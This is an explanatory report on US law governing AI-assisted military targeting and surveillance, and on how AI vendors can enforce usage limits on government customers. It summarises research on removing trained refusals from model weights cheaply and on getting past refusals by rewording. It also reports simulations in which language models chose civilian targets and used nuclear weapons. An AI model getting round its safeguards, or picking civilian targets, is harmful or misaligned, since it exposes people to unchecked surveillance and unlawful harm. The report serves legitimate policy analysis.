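A deputy secretary cannot waive the law of war. Its rules on attacks bind the people who plan, order and carry them out, and the duty to follow those rules stays with those people even when a machine recommends the attack.

Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what a building is used for or choosing a smaller bomb. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that spells out these rules in most detail, but it accepts the basic duties as binding.

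Lawyers judge a commander by what she reasonably believed from the information available at the time. If Maven labels a warehouse as a missile store, she can reasonably trust the label only if she has some idea how often such labels are wrong for similar places and images. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because software can estimate how many people sleep in a building, but the law doesn't specify how many deaths would be excessive.

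Pentagon policy also requires lawyers to review new weapons before the services acquire them. The lawyers check whether the weapon is lawful in itself and in its intended use. A program that only recommends targets is not clearly a weapon, so this requirement may not cover it either.

The rule for nuclear weapons is stricter. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. A president cannot revoke that statement with a memorandum, as Trump did with the 2024 framework. But it is narrower than the 2022 promise, because it covers only the execution of the president's decision,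 while the promise also covered the information behind it, such as a warning of incoming missiles. Congress also wrote "should" rather than "must", and attached no penalty.

### Why target lists mostly escape the directive

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program on a headquarters computer that gives an officer a ranked list of buildings seems to fit that exclusion, even if the military destroys every building on the list that day.

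It is not entirely clear whether targeting software counts as part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with all the related equipment needed to use them, and a lawyer could argue that targeting software is related equipment. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also mentions identifying and prioritising targets. If a court or the Pentagon accepted that argument, Maven would still not need senior review, because a person selects the targets. But its suppliers and users would have to meet the directive's standards for realistic testing, understandable screens and human judgement. Those standards are currently firmer for a missile fired at a target an officer has chosen than for the software that influenced the choice.

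CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* takes a milder position, favouring updates to the existing definitions. The House's draft defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change".

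The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report. The doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It suggests that the speed of war may require complete autonomy, and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, adds that the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement describes present practice and goes further than Directive 3000.09 requires.

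### How much time a person has

A human decision is a real safeguard only if the person has time to make it. The time available per target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the length of their shift, divided by the number of targets. The table below assumes a 12-hour shift with no breaks or other tasks.

| Targets proposed in the shift | Staff time per target, 20 reviewers | Time per target, one officer who approves them all |
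|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 hours | 36 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 7 minutes 12 seconds |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes 24 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 5,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 9 seconds |

In the Army's exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000. With 1,000 targets, a cell of 2,000 could spend 24 hours of staff time on each, while the cell of 20 would have less than 15 minutes.

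A supporter of Maven would answer that the lost hours were mostly drudgery. Staff used to copy coordinates between systems and search for images by hand, and an officer who has all the evidence on one screen may judge better in ten minutes than her predecessor did in a day. Planners also study many targets long before a war begins. This is a fair reply if the officer spends the remaining minutes checking the evidence. If she only checks that the form is complete, the software has in practice selected the target, although under the directive she would still count as the person who selected it.

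### Gaza and Iran

Israel's campaign in Gaza is the best-known case of targeting at this scale. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said on the record in 2023 that its intelligence staff used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new AI system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. He said the military attacked half of those.

The most serious claims come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose interviews were published in April 2024 by the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The officers described a system called Lavender, which scored people by how closely they resembled known militants. They said Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The officers also said the military knew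 from a sample check that about one in ten identifications was wrong.

If those figures are right, one officer could have gone through the entire list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, and some 3,700 of the people on it were wrongly included. The Israeli military rejected the account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check each target against the law and the military's own rules. Both sides agree that people approved the strikes, but they disagree about what approval involved. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records that Israel has not released.

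American officials have publicly confirmed using AI in the 2026 war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools help staff sift large amounts of data in seconds, and that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. He did not name the models. The Washington Post, citing unnamed people familiar with the system, reported that month that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. No public account gives the time officers spent on each target or the number they rejected, figures that would show whether human review worked as a safeguard.

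A strike can go wrong even if the targeting software works as intended. Early in the war, a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. The New York Times reported in March, citing people briefed on preliminary findings, that American officers had used outdated intelligence to set the coordinates. If so, old data was enough to cause the disaster, whether or not an AI model ever processed it. A faster system would leave less time for someone to notice that the target was a school.

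### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested automation bias with a simulated drone mission. In two experiments, 558 participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, said whether it was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their minds.

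When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. Beforehand, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians harmed by strikes so that they would take the task seriously. But the participants were students and members of the public, not trained officers, and they saw each image for well under a second, so they had good reason to doubt their memory. The results show how people behave when they are unsure and cannot check. That is a fair description of an officer with 43 seconds to decide, but it is less relevant to an analyst with an hour and access to the original video.

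Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser who recommends training against automation bias, ran a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more.

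This gives some support to Kahn's case for training, but also suggests that a short course could do harm by making suspicious soldiers overconfident. Many of the Pentagon staff who now use GenAI.mil are presumably at about that stage. Neither study tested language models, which explain their answers in fluent prose. A plausible explanation could make a wrong target harder to reject than one marked only by a yellow box on a video.

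### How language models behave in simulated wars

Amodei opposes letting current models fire unsupervised because they are unreliable. Researchers test this by placing models in simulated crises and recording what the models choose.

Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) bears most directly on targeting. He ran 90 simulations in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as commanders and picked targets over several turns. All of the models chose some civilian objects, which breaches the rule of distinction. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The models also tolerated more simulated civilian casualties as a crisis went on, with the average rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The gap between models suggests that better design could reduce the problem, but it also means that a commander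 can learn little about a new model from tests of a previous one.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, studied strategy by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so testing it only in open-ended games would have been misleading.

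Other tests found less uniform aggression. In 2025, researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An earlier war game by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on much of the broad strategy but differed significantly on particular actions.

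Payne's games lack that human comparison, so we don't know how many human players would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. Models may also play to win when no one will actually die, as people do in board games. Most of these studies used general versions of the models with no military training or testing, and newer models have since been released. Stronger models may do better, but GPT-5.2 behaved differently when given a deadline, which is a reason to test each new model under the conditions in which officers would use it.

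Together, the results support Amodei's refusal where language models would choose the targets. Officials who review weapons under Directive 3000.09 would be unlikely to approve a system that picks a civilian object even once in a typical simulation. The results are much less relevant to a drone that uses a small vision model to recognise one type of tank and that engineers can test thousands of times on a range. The Pentagon could reasonably want such a drone and still agree that no language model should command it.

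## What rules govern AI surveillance by defence and intelligence agencies?

The other use Amodei refuses is mass surveillance of Americans. Surveillance law is much older than the directive on autonomous weapons, and courts play a larger part in it. But most of its rules cover how an agency obtains information, with much less control over what the agency then does with it, which is where a language model is most useful.

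Several of these agencies are part of the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The CIA and the FBI are not, but many of the same laws apply to them.

### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and allows a judge to issue a warrant only if there is probable cause. It protects people inside the United States and Americans abroad. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that it does not protect a foreigner abroad who has no substantial connection to the country.

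A judge approves a search warrant, and another judge may check the search later, usually because a defendant challenges the evidence. This system works badly for intelligence, since most people whose messages an agency reads never face trial and never find out. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

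For decades the government also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose protection for records they hand to a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter*, in 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to a week of phone location records. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of a credit union during one hour. Google's Location History service logged a phone's location about every two minutes. The court held that acquiring even a short stretch of this data is a search, and that users keep their protection even though Google stores the data.

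The justices left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough. Fritze (2026), in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*, reports that Justice Samuel Alito, one of three dissenters, called the opinion an "irresponsible escapade" because it would not change the outcome of the case. The ruling is also limited for intelligence agencies, because it concerns police who compelled a company to hand over data, and *Carpenter* expressly excluded techniques used for foreign affairs or national security.

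### Section 702, which has expired and still operates

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after Senate investigators exposed decades of spying on Americans, including by the Army, which kept files on protesters. To wiretap a person in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally has to show a special court that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent.

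Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for individual orders when the target is a foreigner abroad and the data comes from an American company. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit rules each year for choosing targets and for handling and searching their communications. The surveillance court approves the rules or orders changes. Analysts then choose the targets without a judge reviewing each one.

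An American's messages enter the database whenever she writes to a target. Analysts can then search it for her name or email address without a warrant, in what officials call a US person query. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* cites a surveillance court opinion from April 2022 which found that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches, some of them for donors to a congressional campaign.

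Congress tightened the rules on Section 702 surveillance in 2024. The FBI's US person queries fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Each query now needs prior approval and goes through two audits afterwards. In support of the programme, the report notes that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained NSA reporting based on Section 702.

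The statute itself expired on 12 June 2026. In April the House voted 235 to 191 to extend it to 2029, but in June a Senate vote to take up the bill failed 47 to 52, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Collection continues because the surveillance court approved another year of it in March, and Congress had provided that existing approvals would remain valid after the law expired. The approvals run until 17 March 2027, and companies must still comply. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, but he worried that companies might start refusing to comply.

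The administration wants Congress to restore FISA Section 702 before the year ends, possibly as part of the defence bill (the NDAA). Civil liberties groups want a separate debate, because a vote on the whole bill would give members no chance to add a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. The question was still open on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

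If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target once the March approvals end. The Congressional Research Service notes that two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary". Congress made FISA the exclusive route for most domestic wiretapping, so on Justice Jackson's reasoning, a president's power to issue such an order would be at its weakest.

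The lapse also ended the sections of FISA that required a court order to target an American abroad, though this drew less attention. For new cases, the main remaining safeguard appears to be an executive order that requires the attorney general to find probable cause.

### Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's manual

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12333 in 1981. It governs intelligence work that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not cover, mainly collection outside the United States. If the NSA taps a cable in another country to monitor foreign officials, it normally acts under this order, and no court approves the operation. Agency heads write the procedures for handling information about Americans, and the attorney general approves them. Inspectors general, agency lawyers and the congressional intelligence committees check that agencies comply. A president can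 rewrite the order without Congress.

For the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, those procedures are in Manual 5240.01, which the defence secretary and the attorney general approved in 2016. It covers information about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. An agency may collect this information only for an authorised purpose, such as foreign intelligence, and may not collect it solely to monitor people exercising their constitutional rights. Information counts as collected when the agency receives it, even if nobody has read it.

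The manual also regulates analysis to some extent. Staff must tailor a search so that it returns as little irrelevant information about Americans as practicable. If they search unevaluated data to find Americans, their agency's procedures must require them to record why. The head of the agency or a delegate must approve any planned collection that is unusually large or sensitive. The rules are sensible, but the public rarely sees the records of how staff apply them.

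The manual covers intelligence units. Ordinary headquarters are subject to a separate directive that restricts collecting information about people with no connection to the Pentagon.

### Buying what an agency could not demand

The manual treats information as publicly available if the public can obtain it "by subscription or purchase". This includes location data from phone apps. Many apps pass their users' locations to advertising companies, and data brokers buy the records and resell them. These records, which officials call commercially available information, can show where a phone is each night and which clinic or church its owner visits.

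An agency that buys such a file does not intercept anything, so FISA does not apply. A 1986 statute stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover a broker who obtained the data elsewhere. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchased data. It said its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American part of a phone location database.

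The government has a reasonable case for buying commercially available data without a judge's permission. Marketing firms and foreign spy services can buy the same data from willing sellers, and it would be odd if the NSA were the only buyer that needed permission. Analysts can also use the data to find out whether somebody is following American troops.

In January 2022, a panel reporting to the director of national intelligence concluded that purchased data had clear intelligence value but now included information about nearly everyone, of a kind agencies could once obtain only through targeted collection. The panel warned that such data could help someone blackmail or stalk people, and found that the agencies did not know the full extent of what they were buying. The director's office published the report in June 2023.

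In May 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a policy framework for agencies' data purchases. Agencies must identify sensitive data, record why they want it, restrict access to it and report on their purchases, but they do not need a warrant. In April 2024 the House had voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many purchases. The Senate never voted on it, and newer bills on the subject have not become law. In 2025 The Intercept reported that the director's office was planning a single online marketplace for agencies' data purchases, which would make it easier to know what data they hold.

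*Chatrie* has made the government's legal position harder to defend, though Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) notes that neither *Chatrie* nor *Carpenter* decided whether the government needs a warrant to buy data. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that payment should make no difference. If people keep their rights in data that they knowingly let Google store, they should also keep them in data that a flashlight app collected and sold. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has argued that its purchases raise no constitutional problem because the records carry an advertising number instead of a phone number. This argument is weak, because a phone's locations at night and during the day make its owner fairly easy to identify. But a person has to know about a purchase to challenge it, and the *Chatrie* case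 took seven years.

### Profiling a million people

Suppose an agency buys 30 days of location records for a million people. It wants a half-page profile of each person, covering home, workplace, regular meetings and any sign of hostility to the government. How much would the profiles cost to produce?

In this example, an analyst needs two hours for each profile, works 2,000 hours a year and costs $100 an hour. For the automated version, ordinary mapping software first reduces each person's records to about 150 stops. A language model then reads the list and writes the profile. It reads 5,000 tokens (fragments of text) per person and writes 500, at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Analysts then spend 15 minutes checking each profile in a 1% sample.

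| | Analysts alone | Model, with a 1% check |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model processes | None | 5 billion tokens read, 500 million written |
| Staff time | 2 million hours | 2,500 hours |
| Equivalent staff | 1,000 people for a year | 1.25 people for a year |
| Cost of the model | None | $22,500 |
| Cost of staff | $200 million | $250,000 |
| Total | $200 million | $272,500 |

The total leaves out the price of the data, the engineers and the secure computers, which could easily cost more than the model. The assumptions could also be far off without changing the result much. If the records were as dense as Google's and the model read every location, at 20 tokens each, instead of a list of stops, it would cost about $1.3 million, less than 1% of what the analysts would cost.

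Human checking makes up almost all of the remaining cost, so an agency in a hurry would be tempted to cut it. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, 50,000 people would be mislabelled, and checking the sample would find about 500 of them.

Conventional software could already find a person's home and workplace from such records. An AI model can also interpret the pattern, combine it with other text and answer any further questions an official has. In November, a coalition of more than two dozen groups argued in a letter to Congress that AI makes it cheaper than ever to compile and analyse Americans' data, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. In *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, Jacobs quotes the computer scientist Jason Hong, who expects police to use location searches far more often as costs fall.

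The expense of surveillance used to limit it, even without legislation. An agency that wanted a thousand analysts for a year had to ask for money, and a congressional committee might have asked why. Automating the same work would probably cost too little for a committee to ask.

AI models also make it harder to apply the rules for data that agencies collect under Section 702. Congress defined a query of that data as the use of terms to retrieve communications, so audits begin with the search term. If an analyst asks a model to read a foreign target's mailbox and list everyone who sounds sympathetic, the answer may name Americans even though the request did not. It is unclear whether this counts as a US person query.

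The surveillance court has apparently already dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of an unpublished 2026 ruling. The court reportedly criticised agencies for using filters to narrow broad searches to particular people, including Americans, without logging the filtering as a query. If so, the figure of 7,413 queries is an undercount, and the FBI's high compliance rate covers only the searches it logged.

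Courts could close this gap by treating analysis as a separate search. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that querying stored messages is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, as Locke Step notes. A trial judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant for its queries about one US resident, though she still let prosecutors use the evidence. Both rulings concern communications the government intercepted, and no court has applied the idea to purchased data or to a model's summary.

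### When surveillance is lawful and still counts as mass surveillance

An agency can follow the rules and still carry out mass surveillance, which depends on how many people it watches and whether it has a reason to suspect each of them. It could buy records on a million people for an authorised purpose, get its own officials' approval and arguably stay within the law, while examining people whom nobody suspects of anything.

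US surveillance statutes do not define mass surveillance. The closest official term is "bulk collection", which a 2022 executive order defines as gathering large quantities of signals intelligence without identifiers or search terms. The privacy board reasoned similarly when it found that Section 702 is not a bulk programme, because analysts choose each foreign target individually. That fairly describes how the programme collects data, even though it follows hundreds of thousands of foreigners. The suppliers' terms are broader in some respects.

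| Definition | What it depends on | Would the million profiles count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk collection, in the 2022 order | How an agency gathers signals intelligence | Probably not, because it bought the data |
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | The scale of the surveillance and who is subject to it | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI's published terms | Whether the agency deliberately tracks Americans, including with purchased data | Probably |
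| Collecting or analysing data on large numbers of people inside a country without individual suspicion | Scale and lack of suspicion | Yes |

Pentagon officials have replied that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that the department has no interest in it. Their legal claim is correct for wiretapping. An official who intentionally taps domestic calls without legal authority commits a crime, and Section 702 forbade targeting Americans anywhere. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions, including for authorised law enforcement. If the profiles recorded who went to which protest, keeping them might well break that law.

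The reply is much weaker for purchased data. No statute clearly forbids the Pentagon from buying location data on a million Americans and having a model analyse it. The manual would make this difficult, because the agency would need an authorised purpose, and "hostility to the government" is not foreign intelligence. But an official could describe the same project as a search for foreign agents, and the defence secretary and the attorney general could change the manual without a vote in Congress. President Trump's June memorandum adds no limit on this practice.

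The Pentagon may be sincere about its intentions, but a statement of intent does not bind the next secretary. Its better argument is that a supplier's ban on "mass surveillance" is vague. For example, an agency might check every phone that has passed a naval base against a list of suspected foreign agents. Most of the phones would belong to innocent Americans, but guarding the base is a legitimate task, and officers would not want to debate with a supplier first whether the check counts as mass surveillance. A clear legal definition would help both the Pentagon and its suppliers.

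### The privacy board and the surveillance court

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism programmes from inside the executive branch, with access to classified material. It is meant to have five members from both parties. In January 2025 President Trump removed its Democratic members, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. The board needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum it cannot open or close projects, although staff may continue work that an earlier board approved, according to The Record.

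The full board authorised its April 2026 report on Section 702 in December 2024, but no quorum voted on the result. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics who dismissed the report as the work of one member, while a spokesperson said it followed rules that the full board had adopted. The report contains useful figures, but it also raises the concern that FBI staff now search for Americans too rarely, which is unusual for a privacy watchdog. The board could not currently open an investigation if the NSA began running language models over purchased data.

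Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A trial judge ruled in May 2025 that the president had removed them unlawfully, but a federal appeals court suspended his order (D.C. Circuit, 2025). Their lawyer argued before that court in November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). If they win, the board could regain its quorum, because they and Williams would make three members. The president could also nominate new members for the Senate to confirm.

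The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court still supervises the approvals it gave in March and can hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply. Its 11 judges, whom the chief justice picks from the federal trial courts, sit in secret and usually hear only the government. Since 2024, an outside lawyer has had to take part in the yearly review of Section 702 so that someone can argue the other side. The choice of lawyer can be contentious. Fox News' *GOP rips FISA court for tapping ex-Biden 'disinformation' lawyer* reports Republican anger at the appointment of Jennifer Daskal, who had worked on a Biden administration board against disinformation.

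The filter ruling suggests that the court can still find problems. But the court relies on the government to tell it what analysts are doing, and the public can read its decisions only if the government releases them. Officials had until 13 September to declassify the March ruling but had not published it by mid-November, according to *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026). Members of Congress are therefore debating whether to renew the programme while voters cannot read the court's latest criticism of it. The court also has no general authority over surveillance under Executive Order 12333 or purchases from data brokers, so an agency could compile the million profiles without any of the court's judges seeing the plan.

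## How can a company limit what a government does with its model?

The company whose model wrote those million profiles might not see the plan either. It can forbid such work in advance by making its usage policy part of the contract. Enforcing the ban is harder and depends mostly on who runs the model and what the contract lets the company do after a breach.

### How a usage policy becomes a contract term

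The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most purchases by the US government. FAR's *12.212 Computer software* requires agencies to buy commercial software under the licences that suppliers customarily offer the public, but allows them to reject terms that conflict with federal law or do not "otherwise satisfy the Government's needs". The government gets only the rights in the licence attached to the contract, and officials generally cannot make a supplier grant more. So if a company's standard licence bans mass surveillance and a contracting officer attaches it unchanged, the ban binds the agency.

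The exception for terms that conflict with federal law rarely affects a usage policy. It applies to terms such as a promise to cover the supplier's legal costs without limit, because officials cannot commit money that Congress has not provided. A ban on surveillance does not conflict with federal law, since no law obliges an agency to use a product for every legal purpose. The exception for the government's needs is much broader. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order in effect declares that the Pentagon needs software without suppliers' restrictions, and a company would struggle to persuade a court that it understands those needs better than the Pentagon does.

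The DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, words the exceptions slightly differently. Its *227.7202-1 Policy* lets the department reject a licence that conflicts with federal procurement law or does not satisfy "user needs". A supplier would probably fail if it argued that the users are the analysts and that banning something they never do still satisfies their needs, because the department decides what its analysts do.

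A policy on a company's website offers little protection if the signed contract contradicts it. FAR's *27.405-3 Commercial computer software* tells officials to be cautious about suppliers' standard terms, and gives the contract precedence where the two conflict. The government's overhaul of the FAR keeps the software rule almost unchanged, but now says the government "should", instead of "shall", have only the rights in the licence, which gives officials a little more room to depart from the licence. Other transaction agreements fall outside these rules, so the parties have to negotiate any limits themselves.

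Even a binding limit can be hard to enforce. The standard federal clause for commercial purchases requires a contractor to keep working during a dispute. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, goes further in its standard terms for software licences. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the licence may not suspend service on its own authority unless the contract allows it, and must keep supplying the product while it pursues a legal claim. The usual remedy is money, but the company's loss would be hard to calculate if, for example, an agency had used the model to rank protesters and paid for every prompt. A company that wants to enforce a limit therefore also needs an express right to stop the service.

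### GSA's attempt to ban refusals

In March 2026 GSA proposed a standard clause for AI contracts that would have overridden suppliers' usage policies. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred an AI system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The supplier would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce answers. Apparently, a company would have had to turn off a separate filter but could have kept a refusal trained into the model.

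The same draft required "eyes off" handling of government data. The supplier's staff could read prompts and answers only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the government would see a log each time they did. This is a reasonable protection for sensitive work, but it would have made it hard for a company to look for misuse.

After industry objected, GSA removed the broad licence and the ban on refusals. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that the June version of the clause limits the government's licence to the purposes and work defined in each contract. It also lets suppliers keep their model weights secret, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It keeps the limits on human access to government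 data and would still prevail over conflicting supplier terms.

One requirement became stricter. The March draft asked contractors only for commercial efforts to keep models truthful and free of ideological manipulation, but they would now have to "ensure" it. Pullin and colleagues warn that built-in safety policies could cause problems under this requirement, and advise contractors to record cases in which a model declines a government request. An official could read a refusal to discuss a sensitive subject as bias, so a contractor might prefer a model that refuses less.

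The June draft also divides duties among the model's developer, the cloud operator, the integrator and the company that delivers the finished application. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download (PSC, 2026). Such a developer may not know that a contractor uses its model. GSA invited comments until 3 August and described the draft as a way to gather feedback before further action (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026).

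### Enforcing a limit through the technology

A company has the most control over how its model is used when customers send prompts to servers that it runs. It has less control on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet and is usually operated by someone else. The company loses most of its remaining control once another party has the model's weights.

| Means of enforcement | On a classified or disconnected network | After the company hands over or publishes the weights |
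|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Work as before | Work until someone retrains or edits the model |
| Classifiers that block requests | Work if the operator installs them and leaves them on | The new operator can leave them out |
| Hosting only in the company's cloud | Helps only if the company also runs the classified servers | Lost |
| Cleared staff on site | Can observe what the contract and the government allow | Can observe only if the operator invites them |
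| Audit logs | Record use, but normally stay with the government | The new operator decides whether to keep them |
| Suspension of service | The company can withhold support and new versions, but may be unable to stop the installed model | The company can withhold only support and later versions |

A developer can train a model to refuse forbidden requests by rewarding it for declining them. This behaviour is part of the model's weights, so it works even on a computer with no connection to the developer. But a model cannot check what a request is for, and a user can often get round a refusal by rewording the request. Developers also adjust refusals for military customers. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it advertised that the models refused less when handling classified material.

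Anyone who holds a model's weights, including a defence ministry with a few competent engineers, can cheaply remove most of its refusals. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor to retrain the largest Llama 2 chat model until it refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests. The next year Andy Arditi and colleagues switched off refusals in 13 open-weight models by removing a single pattern from each model's internal calculations.

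Classifiers are separate from the model, so a company can update them without retraining it. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its classifiers cut the success rate of automated attempts to extract dangerous weapons information from 86% to 4.4%. But mass surveillance is harder to recognise from the wording of a request than a question about making nerve gas, because it depends on whose data it is and why somebody wants it.

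Suppose analysts send a model a million prompts a day, of which 100 break the contract. A classifier catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate prompts, or about 5,000, so only one flag in 57 is a real breach. If the classifier blocks everything it flags, it interrupts thousands of legitimate tasks a day, which no military would tolerate for long. If people check the flagged prompts first, at five minutes each, the work takes about 53 full-time reviewers with security clearances. The company would also need permission to read the prompts.

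Hosting a model only in the cloud avoids handing its weights to the customer, but the developer's control still depends on who runs the servers. On an ordinary commercial service, the developer can close an account in minutes. Anthropic could not do this with Claude Gov, which also ran in a cloud, because other companies and the government controlled the servers. Cloud-only terms also keep a model off drones and other equipment that has to work without a connection. They are therefore a fairly effective limit on autonomous weapons, at least those that must operate where an enemy jams communications.

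Company staff with security clearances can notice things that an automated classifier would miss, such as the purpose of a project, but they cannot freely report what they see. An engineer who sees a forbidden use on a classified network may commit a crime if she describes it to an executive without the right clearance. The company may also be unable to see the audit logs that would prove a breach, because they normally belong to the customer. A contract could let an inspector general or an agreed outside auditor examine the logs, which would protect secrets better than sending them to the company.

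A company that cannot stop an installed model can still refuse to supply the next one. Refusing would take months to have any effect, but the threat is serious because a year-old model is often well behind its competitors. The threat is weaker when a rival is ready to provide a replacement.

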